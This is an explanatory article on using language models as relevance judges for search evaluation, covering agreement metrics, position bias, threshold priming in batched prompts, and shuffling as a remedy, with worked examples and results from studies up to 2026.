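# Language models as judges of retrieved documents: position bias, inconsistency, cost and calibration

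## How a language model judges retrieved documents

Information retrieval is the study of how to find the documents in a large collection that answer a person's query. Web search engines, legal databases and chatbots that look up sources before they reply all do this. Comparing two search systems requires judging how good the documents are that each one returns. For decades that meant paying people to read and grade them. Since late 2022, search companies and researchers have handed much of this grading to large language models. A program gives the model a prompt containing the query, a document and a description of the grades, and the model returns a grade. The model and its prompt together are called the *judge*, and the grade is called a *relevance label*.

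### How a search system gets its score

Researchers compare search systems on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, queries, and relevance labels that record how well particular documents answer particular queries. The design goes back to Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. Its best-known use is in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run every year since 1991.

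*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how TREC collects its labels. Each team runs its system on the same queries and submits a "run", which is a set of ranked lists of documents, one for each query. Nobody can read every document for every query (the TREC 2024 collection held 113.5 million passages), so the organisers merge the top few documents from each run into a pool and give it to an assessor. Scoring treats documents outside the pool as not relevant.

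A metric turns the labels into a number. The usual one is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It starts from DCG, which adds up the labels of the first $k$ documents and counts each one for less the further down the list it stands:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the label of the document at rank $i$, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering of the labelled documents for that query. A perfect list scores 1, and a system's score is its average over all queries. Some researchers replace $rel_i$ with $2^{rel_i}-1$, which makes a document labelled 3 count seven times as much as one labelled 1, instead of three times. Both versions are common, according to *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015), so a score is hard to interpret unless its author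 says which version it uses.

Suppose a query has three labelled documents, with labels 3, 2 and 0, and a system returns them in the order 3, 0, 2. Its DCG@3 is 3 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The best order gives 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26, so nDCG@3 is 0.94. If the labeller had given the useless document a 1 instead of a 0, the same list would have a DCG@3 of 4.63 out of a possible 4.76, and its nDCG@3 would rise to 0.97.

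### From the first tests to TREC 2024

Human labels are expensive. By Soboroff's account, a typical TREC track occupies six contractors for two to four weeks. Human labels are also incomplete. If a new system finds a relevant document that no pooled run had found, the document has no label, counts as not relevant, and lowers the system's score. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) describes such "holes" as a reason older collections underrate newer systems. A language model judge can label the missing documents in minutes.

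Some of the earliest tests date from January and February 2023. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 relabel the 10,828 passages that assessors had graded for a 2021 TREC track. When the grades were merged into relevant and not relevant, the model agreed with the assessors on 83% of the passages they had called not relevant but only 42% of those they had called relevant. The retrieval run that scored best with the human labels also scored best with the model's labels.

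Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) reported in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Bing had used language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. They collected careful feedback from real searchers and chose the model and prompt that agreed with it best. Measured against that feedback, the model was 28% more accurate than a typical crowd worker, and Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than the same baseline. The model was an in-house version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not run.

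*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) is an open reproduction of the Bing method using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the same year, eight teams submitted 42 sets of model-made labels for one TREC collection to a challenge. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues describe the challenge in *Judging the Judges* and released its data. TREC then used UMBRELA live, alongside NIST's assessors, on 77 runs from 19 teams. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) found that UMBRELA and the assessors ranked the runs in much the same order, though the assessors graded more strictly.

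Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the dispute over the method continues. Soboroff argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it. A judge is then just another retrieval system, and a score against its labels measures how closely other systems resemble it. A system better than the judge cannot score higher than the judge, because it loses marks wherever the two differ. Faggioli and colleagues share this worry and offer a partial answer, which is to use a judge that is too slow and costly to serve as a search engine, or one that has facts the tested systems lack. They concede that extra facts only move the problem, since gathering them would take either human labour or machines whose findings the search systems could also use. Soboroff allows that a judge with more knowledge than the tested systems may give a useful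 measurement. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a given judge has such an advantage, which researchers would have to establish case by case.

### The UMBRELA prompt

UMBRELA's prompt contains the query, one passage and four grades, which come from TREC's own scale:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material.
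- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

The prompt then breaks the task into steps. The model should consider what the searcher intended, measure how well the passage matches that intent, measure how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these to reach a single whole-number score. It must return only the score, without any reasoning.

One paragraph of the prompt conflicts with the list of grades. It tells the model to give a 3 if the passage refers only and entirely to the topic, so a passage that is wholly about the topic but never answers the query earns a 1 under the list and a 3 under this instruction. The version that TREC used in 2024 doesn't include this paragraph. It also words the top grades differently, so a partial answer can earn a 3 if the passage is dedicated to the query. Labels from the two versions therefore don't strictly measure the same thing.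 TREC 2025 replaced the scale with grades from 0 to 4 that depend on how many parts of a long, many-sided question a passage covers (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

In the UMBRELA paper, the judge reproduced about 75% of the human 0s, 50% of the 1s, 30% of the 2s and 45% of the 3s. It did worst in the middle of the scale, apart from an odd group of passages that people graded 3 and the judge graded 0. One of these passages described the Thai flag, while the query asked about the daily life of Thai people. The judge's label looks better here, but a comparison with human labels still counts it as an error.

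### Four ways to ask

UMBRELA judges pointwise, meaning one document per call. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares this with three other formats. The call counts below are for 30 documents and one query, with each question asked once.

| Format | What one call returns | Calls | Absolute labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | a label for one document | 30 | yes |
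| Batched | a label for every document in the batch | 3, in batches of ten | yes |
| Pairwise | the more relevant of two documents | 435 | no |
| Listwise | the whole list in order of relevance | 1 | no |

Pointwise judging puts one document in each prompt, so document order cannot affect the label. However, it needs a separate call for each document, and the model cannot compare documents. Batched judging puts several documents in one prompt. This takes fewer calls and lets the model compare documents, but it also allows position bias, a change in a document's label caused only by its place in the prompt.

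Pairwise judging is an easier task, and there is evidence that models do it well. Arabzadeh and Clarke compared several kinds of GPT-4o judgment on four collections. When people had given one document the top grade for a query and another the bottom grade, the pairwise judge chose the better one 91% of the time on average. UMBRELA's labels put the two in the right order 79% of the time. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. Arabzadeh and Clarke also asked about each pair twice, with the documents swapped, and counted conflicting answers as a tie. To limit the cost, they sampled fewer than seven pairs per document.

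A larger difficulty is that pairwise comparisons don't show whether a document is useful at all, since it can win every one just because the others are worse. Listwise ranking has the same problem, because it has to put some document first even when all of them are useless. nDCG needs a label for each document, so it can't be computed directly from either format. Arabzadeh and Clarke instead counted each document's wins and used a metric that needs only an order. On all three TREC collections, the pairwise judge then reproduced the human ranking of search systems slightly less well than UMBRELA did, although it was better at judging single pairs. Anyone building a test collection with graded labels therefore has to use the pointwise or batched format.

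### Three measures of agreement

The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often its labels match human ones. The trouble is that most documents are not relevant, so a lazy labeller matches often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate to expect from two labellers who assign their labels independently, each in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

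Take 100 documents, of which people call 20 relevant. The judge calls 40 relevant and is right about 18 of them.

| | People: relevant | People: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: relevant | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Judge: not relevant | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two agree on 18 + 58 = 76 documents, so $p_o$ is 0.76. By chance they would both label 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of documents relevant and 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% not relevant, so $p_e$ is 0.56. Kappa is 0.20/0.44, or about 0.45. A judge that labeled every document not relevant would agree with people more often, 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

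UMBRELA's kappa in the 2024 tests was between 0.31 and 0.37 on four grades, and between 0.42 and 0.50 with the grades merged into two. The four-grade figures are lower mostly because that kappa, in the form used for UMBRELA, counts only exact matches, so a 2 in place of a 3 is penalized as much as a 0 in place of a 3. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues calculated a two-grade kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors from an older study.

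Kappa compares two labellers. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of them, or any number of repeated runs of one judge, and it tolerates missing labels:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed among labels of the same document, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to documents at random. Alpha depends heavily on how the analyst measures disagreement. Suppose a judge labels four documents twice and returns 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 3 and 3, and 2 and 3. Alpha is 0.70 if any mismatch counts as a full disagreement, but 0.93 if disagreement is the squared distance between grades, because 2 against 3 then counts as a small disagreement.

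Kendall's tau compares two rankings, here two rankings of search systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.9 means that the rankings disagree on the order of one pair in twenty. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest 0.9 as the minimum for a judge, because two independent sets of human labels on an older TREC collection gave a tau of 0.8956. Tau counts a swap between the two best systems the same as a swap between two poor ones, though researchers usually care far more about the first.

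### Three questions, three answers

Kappa, alpha and tau measure different things, and a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the others. Kappa against human labels measures how well the judge's labels match people's. Alpha over repeated runs measures how consistent the judge's labels are, so a judge that gave the same wrong labels in every run would still score well. Tau measures how closely the judge's ranking of systems matches people's.

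The gap between kappa and tau is clearest in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), which ran the UMBRELA prompt on models of very different sizes. On the TREC 2023 collection, GPT-4o had a four-grade kappa of 0.308, while the much smaller FLAN-T5-large had 0.062, barely above chance. Tau fell only from 0.911 to 0.868. On tau alone the two judges look nearly interchangeable, even though the small model's kappa alone would be reason to reject it.

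Agreement between language model judges and people on how systems rank also depends on the metric. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews studies on Brazilian Portuguese collections in which judges and people ranked systems similarly on nDCG@10 but not on P@10, the share of relevant documents in the top ten.

### Bias and noise

A poor judge can yield a good ranking of systems because some errors cancel and others do not. Write the judge's label for document $d$ as

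$$J_d = H_d + b + e_d$$

where $H_d$ is the human label, $b$ is a systematic bias and $e_d$ is random noise that averages to zero. Over $n$ documents with independent noise, the noise in the average label shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the bias stays where it was. If the noise on one label has a standard deviation of 0.8 grades and the bias is 0.3, then averaging 100 labels leaves noise of 0.08 and a bias of 0.3. With 10,000 labels the noise is 0.008, and the bias is still 0.3. Thomas and colleagues make the same point about human labellers. If they do not realise that some searchers only want to reach a particular site, more labels from the same people will repeat the mistake.

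Kappa does not show whether a judge's errors lean in one direction or cancel out. The judge in the worked example made 22 errors upward and 2 downward, so it labelled 40% of documents relevant when the true figure was 20%. A judge that made 12 errors in each direction would also agree with people on 76 documents, but it would get the share of relevant documents exactly right. It would be the better judge for estimating an average, even though its kappa would be far lower, at 0.25.

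If a judge overrates all documents by the same amount, every system's score rises, but the ranking of the systems may well stay the same. Bias is a bigger problem when it depends on a feature that is more common in one system's results. Soboroff cites a study in which models' false positives seemed to be associated with passages that contained the query's words. Such an error would favour systems that rely on keyword matching. An overall agreement figure can hide this, so *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) groups similar query–document pairs and measures agreement within each group.

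Noise in a model's judgements has two sources. Some of it changes from run to run, and averaging repeated judgements of the same document reduces it. The rest comes from how the model reads a particular document, so it recurs on every run, and only labelling more documents reduces its effect.

The same fault can produce bias or inconsistency, depending on how the documents are ordered. A batched judge may grade documents lower near the end of the prompt. If the batch always keeps the search engine's order, the judge penalizes low-ranked documents every time, which is a bias. If the program shuffles the batch before each call, the penalty falls on different documents each time, and averaging over several calls spreads it evenly.

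## The order of documents in the prompt

When a prompt holds two or more documents, their order can change the labels the judge returns. This can happen in every format except pointwise judging. The effect ranges from no measurable change to the complete loss of a ranking.

### What position bias is

Suppose a batch has $K$ slots. Let $J(d,s,c)$ be the label that a judge gives document $d$ in slot $s$ while the other documents stand in arrangement $c$. The effect of the slot on that document is

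$$B(d,s)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[J(d,s,c)\big]-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_c\big[J(d,t,c)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_c$ is the average over random arrangements of the same other documents. The first term is the document's average label in slot $s$, and the second is its average label over all slots. A judge has position bias if $B$ differs from zero for some document and slot. In practice an experimenter keeps the set of items fixed and moves one of them through every slot, which is how *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect in multiple-choice questions.

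Several other things have similar names. People who use search engines click the top results partly because they are at the top, and researchers call this position bias too. It distorts click logs but does not affect how a model processes a prompt. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) cites literature on it going back to at least 2008. The rank discount in nDCG is a deliberate weight in the metric and does not change the label. *PosIR* (2026) uses the term for a fault in search engines that favour documents whose answer comes near the beginning of the text.

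Threshold priming is the effect easiest to confuse with position bias, because it also appears only when a prompt holds several documents. It occurs when the quality of earlier documents affects how the model judges later ones. Experiments on position bias move a document between slots and randomise its neighbours, while experiments on threshold priming keep the document in place and change the ones before it.

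### Batches of 10, 30 and 90 passages

The main evidence on batched labels comes from Korikov and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro on three collections. Two are public TREC collections. The third has 100 legal queries and passages from 100,000 documents of a legal technology company, and because it is private, it is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. A search engine supplied 30 or 90 passages for each query. The models labelled the passages one at a time, in batches of 10 or 30, or all in one prompt, using UMBRELA's four grades. Each passage's final score was the average of its 1 to 15 labels.

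To look for position bias, the researchers put the 90 passages in 15 random orders and averaged the labels at each position, separately for relevant and irrelevant passages. In batches of 30, the two averages stayed apart throughout. In a single batch of 90, they had almost converged by the end. GPT-4o also did badly in the middle of the long batch, a pattern known from earlier work on long prompts as "lost in the middle". Even the longest prompt, at about 24,000 words, was well within the models' limits.

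A late position in the prompt can lower every label by half a grade and still leave relevant passages above irrelevant ones. The batches of 90 had a worse problem, because relevant and irrelevant passages got the same average label. Such labels carry no information about the passages, and no later correction can restore it.

A second test kept the search engine's order and compared the labels with those from one-at-a-time judging. GPT-4o's labels for the whole list stayed close to its single-passage labels, but were a little higher at the front and the tail. Sonnet and Nova Pro gave much lower labels when judging the whole list than when judging passages one at a time, except at the very front. Cutting the list into batches without shuffling produced a peak in the labels at the start of each batch. With batches of ten, the passage at rank 11 tends to get a higher label than the one at rank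 10 only because it opens the second batch.

The table gives the quality of the labels on the legal collection with 90 passages per query, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 when every relevant passage scores above every irrelevant one. The first number in each cell is for one label per passage, and the second is for the average of 15 labels.

| How the judge received 90 passages | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3 | Amazon Nova Pro |
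|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 20 → 29 | 15 → 20 | 15 → 20 |
| Batches of 30, search engine's order | 20 → 34 | 13 → 21 | 18 → 28 |
| Batches of 30, shuffled before cutting | 20 → 36 | 14 → 27 | 17 → 31 |
| One batch of 90, search engine's order | 16 → 26 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 20 |
| One batch of 90, shuffled | 14 → 29 | 11 → 21 | 13 → 20 |

With one label per passage, a single batch of 90 performs worst for every model. Fifteen shuffled rounds raise it to about the level of judging passages one at a time, but shuffled batches of 30 still do better. Part of the gain from 15 labels comes from repetition alone, since some gain also appears in the rows where the order never changed.

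Shuffling can also make a single call look worse. When GPT-4o labelled all 90 legal passages in one prompt and the program sorted them by label, nDCG@10 was 43.5% with the search engine's order and 29.0% with a shuffled list. The gap probably has two causes. The search engine had already put most good passages at the front, where the model tells passages apart best. Many passages also tie because there are only four grades, and the program broke ties in the search engine's order. The higher figure therefore partly reflects the search engine's ranking.

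### Listwise ranking of shuffled lists

The same experiments included listwise ranking. On the legal collection with 30 passages, GPT-4o reached an nDCG@10 of 46.2% with the passages in the search engine's order and 13.9% with them shuffled. Sonnet and Nova Pro fell just as far, to 12.6% and 13.8%. The search engine's own order scored 37.2%, so shuffling lowered the score by more than the model had raised it. Combining 15 shuffled rankings left GPT-4o at 13.9%.

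Korikov and colleagues found that the model often returned the same slot numbers, such as 3, 12 and 13, for several different shuffles of one list. A ranking that always picks the same slots from a shuffled list is a random ranking of the passages. This explains why three models from three companies scored within about a point of each other. It also explains why averaging failed, because combining random rankings gives another random ranking.

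This may not be a general weakness of listwise ranking. The models could clearly read the shuffled passages, since GPT-4o scored 44.5% with the labelling prompt on the same kind of shuffled list of 30. Identical outputs for different shuffles might come from the models, the wording of this one listwise prompt, or a fault in the code that fills in the prompt.

Earlier work with shuffled lists did not find this problem. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffled each list 20 times and combined the 20 rankings into the one that disagrees with them on the fewest pairs. This beat a single ranking in the original order in 13 of 16 combinations of model and collection. On the TREC 2019 collection, with 20 passages from a keyword search, GPT-4 rose from 60.9% to 64.9%. Korikov and colleagues used the same combining program on the same collection with 30 passages, also from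 a keyword search, and GPT-4o scored 33.0%. Shuffling therefore does not by itself ruin listwise ranking. Something else in the newer set-up caused the low score, and the model, the prompt and the length of the list all differ.

Other models, however, have scored far worse when the order changed. *Sliding Windows Are Not the End* (2024) trained an open model, RankMistral, to rank 100 passages in one pass. On TREC 2019 it scored 72.6% with passages in keyword-search order, 20.3% in random order and 5.3% in reverse. Its training data may explain the drop. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), Qiao, Huang and colleagues suspect two causes of position bias: an architecture that gives more weight to early text and less to text far from the query, and training lists that mostly put relevant passages first, which teach a model to prefer early positions. They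 trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and tested each on ten collections, with passages in the search engine's order and then shuffled. When the test passages were shuffled, the average score of the version trained only on unshuffled lists fell from 50.2% to 40.3%. With randomly shuffled training lists, the score fell only from 51.6% to 49.8%, and with lists that placed each passage evenly across the positions, it stayed at 51.9%. Most of this model's sensitivity to order therefore came from its training data.

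The identifier attached to a passage can affect ranking separately from the passage's position in the prompt. *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) changed only the order of the identifiers. RankZephyr, another open ranking model, lost 3.7 points of nDCG@10 when the identifiers were in random order and 5.3 when they were reversed, while the scores of two models with a different design barely changed.

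*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) found listwise results "highly sensitive" to the starting order. Recent open models still have this problem. Reversing the list lowered the score of *ResRank* (2026) by more than 6 points on average across a standard suite of collections, and it lowered the score of one of three models in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) by 13 points.

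### Shuffling tests on models of 2026

The broadest recent test is Gruber's *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026). Decision models, a class that appeared in September 2026, return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Gruber gave them a query and up to 100 passages, asked which passage was most relevant, and ranked the passages by their probabilities. The table shows nDCG@10 on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims on which the keyword search alone scores 67.9%. Both runs ordered tied passages randomly, so the search engine's ranking could not raise the scores by breaking ties.

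| Model | Search engine's order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drex Max v1.1 | 52.5 | 18.0 | −34.5 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.7 | −13.0 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 80.2 | 75.3 | −4.9 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | 80.0 | 80.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.2 | 79.3 | +1.1 |

Drex Max's score fell almost as sharply as GPT-4o's had on the legal lists, although it was then the top decision model on a public leaderboard. It scored 79.3% when it judged one passage at a time, so the problem comes from combining this model with a long list of options. Gemini Decision 1's score did not fall on any of the three collections Gruber shuffled. A newer version of a model can also behave differently from the older one, as the two Perplexity rows show.

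Gruber points out that relying on the first-stage order does no harm in a search product, because that order is mostly right. It does harm in a judge, because if the judge receives the passages in the order that one of the compared search systems produced, that system's ranking influences the labels.

These tests cover ranking, not graded labels. The nearest recent evidence on models that score a whole list in one call comes from another task. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to score sets of written statements, and the scores often just followed the order in which the statements appeared. The paper also found that ranking all the statements in one call "frequently gives degenerate rankings", even with the most capable models of the time. Newer models have reduced the problem in some cases, but using a stronger model does not guarantee avoiding it.

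### Swapping two documents

A simple test for position bias between two documents is to ask the model twice, swapping their order, and see whether it picks the same document. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, ran this test on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Using TREC 2019 and 2020 queries, they grouped each query's passages by human grade into best, acceptable and unacceptable, then drew up to 20 pairs per query for each combination of groups. The models had to choose one passage from each pair and could not call a tie.

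The models reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of pairs. The lowest figure, for Llama 3.2 on the 2020 queries, is probably a misprint, because the other two shares in its row add up to 70%, which leaves 30%. Reversals were most common when the passages were close in quality, but the models still reversed their choice in nearly a third of cases when a best passage was paired with an unacceptable one.

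On the 2019 queries, Qwen 3 chose the better passage in both orders for 50.6% of pairs, chose the worse one in both orders for 4.0%, and changed its choice when the order changed for 45.4%. If it judges each pair only once, in a random order, it will be right on half of the pairs in that last group by chance. Its measured accuracy is then 50.6 + 22.7, or about 73%, which doesn't show that nearly half the answers depended on the order. If it judges each pair in both orders, its consistent answers are right 93% of the time, but almost half the pairs are left undecided.

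The model's confidence does not identify the unreliable pairs. In about 75% of the reversed pairs, the model assigned a probability above 0.95 to its choice in both orders.

Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, call a model *permutation consistent* on a pair if it returns the same winner every time, in both orders, over a set number of repetitions. They tested three unnamed models, from mid-sized to among the largest available, on 1,449 pairs of TREC documents whose human grades differed by at least two. Each model judged each pair 12 times in each order. The models were permutation consistent on 73%, 80% and 44% of the pairs. These are easy pairs, but the criterion is strict, because one different answer out of 24 is enough to fail.

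The direction of the bias also varied from pair to pair within the same collection. The least consistent model favoured the first document on 33% of pairs and the second on 23%. An average over all pairs would show a mild preference for the first slot, although the order influenced more than half of the decisions. Bito, Ren and He (2026) similarly conclude in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* that evening out how often the item in each slot is ranked first does not make a model's rankings of recommendation lists consistent. A fixed correction, such as subtracting a bonus for the first slot, is therefore a poor remedy, whereas asking in both orders deals with each pair separately.

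Asking once in each order leaves many pairs tied, and Vardasbi and colleagues found a way to break the ties with few extra calls. For all but 1% to 5% of the document pairs, at least one of the two orders gave the same answer in all 12 repetitions. Their explanation is that in one order the bias and the model's real preference favor the same document, so the answer never changes, while in the other order they conflict and the answer may vary. Their method therefore asks in both orders and repeats until one document has a majority. Repeating usually breaks a tie because the answer eventually changes in the order where bias and preference conflict. This took 3.1 to 4.8 calls per pair on average and was as accurate as making all 24 calls, and clearly more accurate than asking once in each order.

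For larger and newer models, the evidence on pairs comes from judging summaries, not retrieved documents. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) swapped the order of 1,200 pairs for each of four judges. The verdict flipped in 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position. A model's size and recency are poor guides to whether order affects its verdicts.

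### Threshold priming

Falk Scholer and colleagues found in 2013 that human assessors who first saw poor documents gave higher grades to later ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked whether language models do the same when they judge documents in batches.

They ran 20 trials for each of ten TREC 2019 queries that had plenty of passages at every grade. In each trial they drew four or eight passages that human assessors had graded 2, then built two batches that ended with these passages. One batch began with passages graded 3 and the other with passages graded 0. Since the grade-2 passages occupied the same slots in both batches, any difference in their labels has to come from the passages before them.

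The table gives the average label of the grade-2 passages over the ten queries, first after grade-3 passages and then after grade-0 passages.

| Model | 4 before, 4 judged | 4 before, 8 judged | 8 before, 8 judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 / 1.86 | 1.42 / 1.80 | 1.30 / 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 / 1.67 | 1.24 / 1.74 | 1.29 / 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 / 2.07 | 1.91 / 2.08 | 1.97 / 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 / 2.04 | 1.81 / 1.83 | 1.75 / 1.70 |

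Good passages lowered the labels of the passages after them for most models and set-ups. GPT-4o was the most affected. With eight passages in front, labels were about three quarters of a grade lower after good passages than after useless ones, enough to move a passage from "has some answer" to "does not answer". On a query about the life cycle of fleas, the same passages averaged 1.0 after good ones and 2.1 after useless ones.

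Llama 2 70B is the exception. It showed the effect when four passages preceded the four being judged, no effect when four preceded eight, and a slight reversal when eight preceded eight. The reversal is weak evidence (p = 0.049, in one of twelve comparisons), though labels were significantly higher after good passages on five of the ten queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reversal may resemble anchoring, in which a high first grade raises the next one. The effect also depends on the query: for one about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o gave higher labels after good passages in two of the three set-ups.

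In ordinary use, a batch normally opens with high-quality passages because search engines put their best results first. This order resembles the condition that lowered labels, and it lowers the labels of passages further down the list.

A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy from psychology, where some personality traits are associated with weaker cognitive biases. The prompt told the model to act as a person high or low in one of five traits, such as openness or neuroticism, which made ten personalities. The experiment covered 49 queries from TREC 2021 and 2022, three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B) and eight combinations of batch length and grade. It measured bias as the difference between a passage's average label after good passages and after poor ones. High agreeableness reduced this difference in all eight combinations for both Llama models and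 in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent, reducing it in six of eight combinations for each model. No personality worked in every case, and the best one also varied with the type of query.

A more serious weakness is that the study did not check the labels against human ones. A judge that gives every passage a 1 shows no threshold priming, so a smaller difference could mean that the judge is fairer or only that it distinguishes less between passages. The count of improved combinations also does not show how large the improvements were. This evidence is too weak to justify relying on personality prompts as a remedy.

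Both studies used models that are now old. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which reports a related experiment outside retrieval, suggests that the general weakness persists. Seven of the eight models tested gave lower scores when the prompt included information from an earlier evaluation. This shows sensitivity to an earlier verdict in the prompt, which is not quite the same as sensitivity to earlier documents.

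### What shuffling repairs

Chen and colleagues recommended judging the same documents several times in random orders, and Korikov and colleagues found that shuffling gave the best results when each passage had 15 labels. A simple model shows why it works and where it stops working. Write the label of document $d$ on call $r$ as

$$J_{d,r}=\theta_d+b_{s(d,r)}+\varepsilon_{d,r}$$

Here $\theta_d$ is the value the judge would give the document without any slot effect, $b_s$ is the effect of slot $s$, $s(d,r)$ is the slot the document occupies on that call, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. If the order never changes, the average over many calls approaches $\theta_d+b_s$. If the program shuffles before every call, a document is equally likely to land in any slot, and its average label approaches

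$$\theta_d+\bar b,\qquad \bar b=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}b_s$$

Every document now has the same $\bar b$, so the differences between documents are right. The overall level may still be wrong, which matters if labels of 2 or more are counted as relevant.

The number of shuffles needed depends on the size of the slot effects. Suppose the ten slots of a batch shift a document's label by evenly spaced amounts from +0.45 to −0.45. In a fixed order, the first document always has an advantage of 0.9 grades over the last. With a single random shuffle, the slot effect on a document's label has a standard deviation of 0.29. Averaging over 15 shuffles reduces this to 0.07. In the listwise experiments of Tang and colleagues, five shuffles gave on average 67% of the improvement that twenty gave.

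Rotation is an alternative that makes the slot effects exactly equal, not just equal on average. The program moves every document along by one slot on each of $K$ calls, so each document occupies each slot once. Swapping a pair is the case $K=2$. But rotation leaves almost every document behind the same neighbour on nearly every call, so any threshold priming from that neighbour stays. Random shuffling varies the neighbours as well as the slots.

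The timing of shuffling also matters for threshold priming. If the program cuts the search engine's list into batches before shuffling within each batch, the top documents always share a batch with other strong documents, and the bottom ones with weak documents. Priming then lowers the labels in the top batch on every call. Shuffling the whole list before cutting it gives each document new neighbours each time. Korikov and colleagues compared the two methods on lists of 30 legal passages in batches of ten, with 15 labels each. Shuffling first was better by one point for GPT-4o and by three for Sonnet and Nova Pro. They attribute the gain to the greater variety of prompts, though weaker priming may also contribute. Neither method can fix differences between queries, because when a query has many good documents, they have strong neighbours in any order.

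The model above assumes that a slot adds the same amount to every label. In the batches of 90 that assumption fails, because the late slots stopped separating good passages from bad. A better description is

$$J_{d,r}=a_s+g_s\,\theta_d+\varepsilon_{d,r}$$

where $g_s$ measures how strongly the label in slot $s$ responds to the document's real relevance. Averaging over random orders gives $\bar a+\bar g\,\theta_d$. Shuffling treats all documents alike, but it cannot raise $\bar g$. Say that $g_s$ is 1 in the first 30 slots and 0 in the other 60. Then $\bar g$ is one third, and a passage worth a 3 and a passage worth a 0 end up only one grade apart. The noise is as large as before, so it takes at least nine times as many readings of each passage to separate the two as reliably as batches of 30 would. If $g_s$ is 0 in every slot, no number of calls helps, and that is what happened to the shuffled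 listwise rankings that always returned the same slot numbers. The mathematical guarantee that Tang and colleagues prove for their method has a matching condition: in every ranking, at least one pair of documents must be in the right order for a reason other than chance.

If a model can no longer distinguish passages by relevance, the remedy is a shorter batch. Korikov and colleagues found that 30 passages were few enough for the models they tested and 90 were too many. Gruber's results with decision models also favor shorter batches. In a pilot with 20 candidates, shuffling changed the score of each of three models by at most 1.6 points on SciFact. Perplexity v1.3 ran on 35 test sets in both orders. Shuffling lowered its score by about 3 points on the three groups of sets with up to 100 candidates per prompt and a useful first-stage order, and by less than 1 point on the two groups with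 20 candidates. These limits will change with the model and the length of the passages.

An easy way to check a new judge is to have it label the same sample of batches in the search engine's order, in reverse and shuffled, then group the labels by position in the batch. If the average label changes along the batch, shuffling will correct for it. If the labels for relevant and irrelevant documents become more similar towards the end, the batch is too long.

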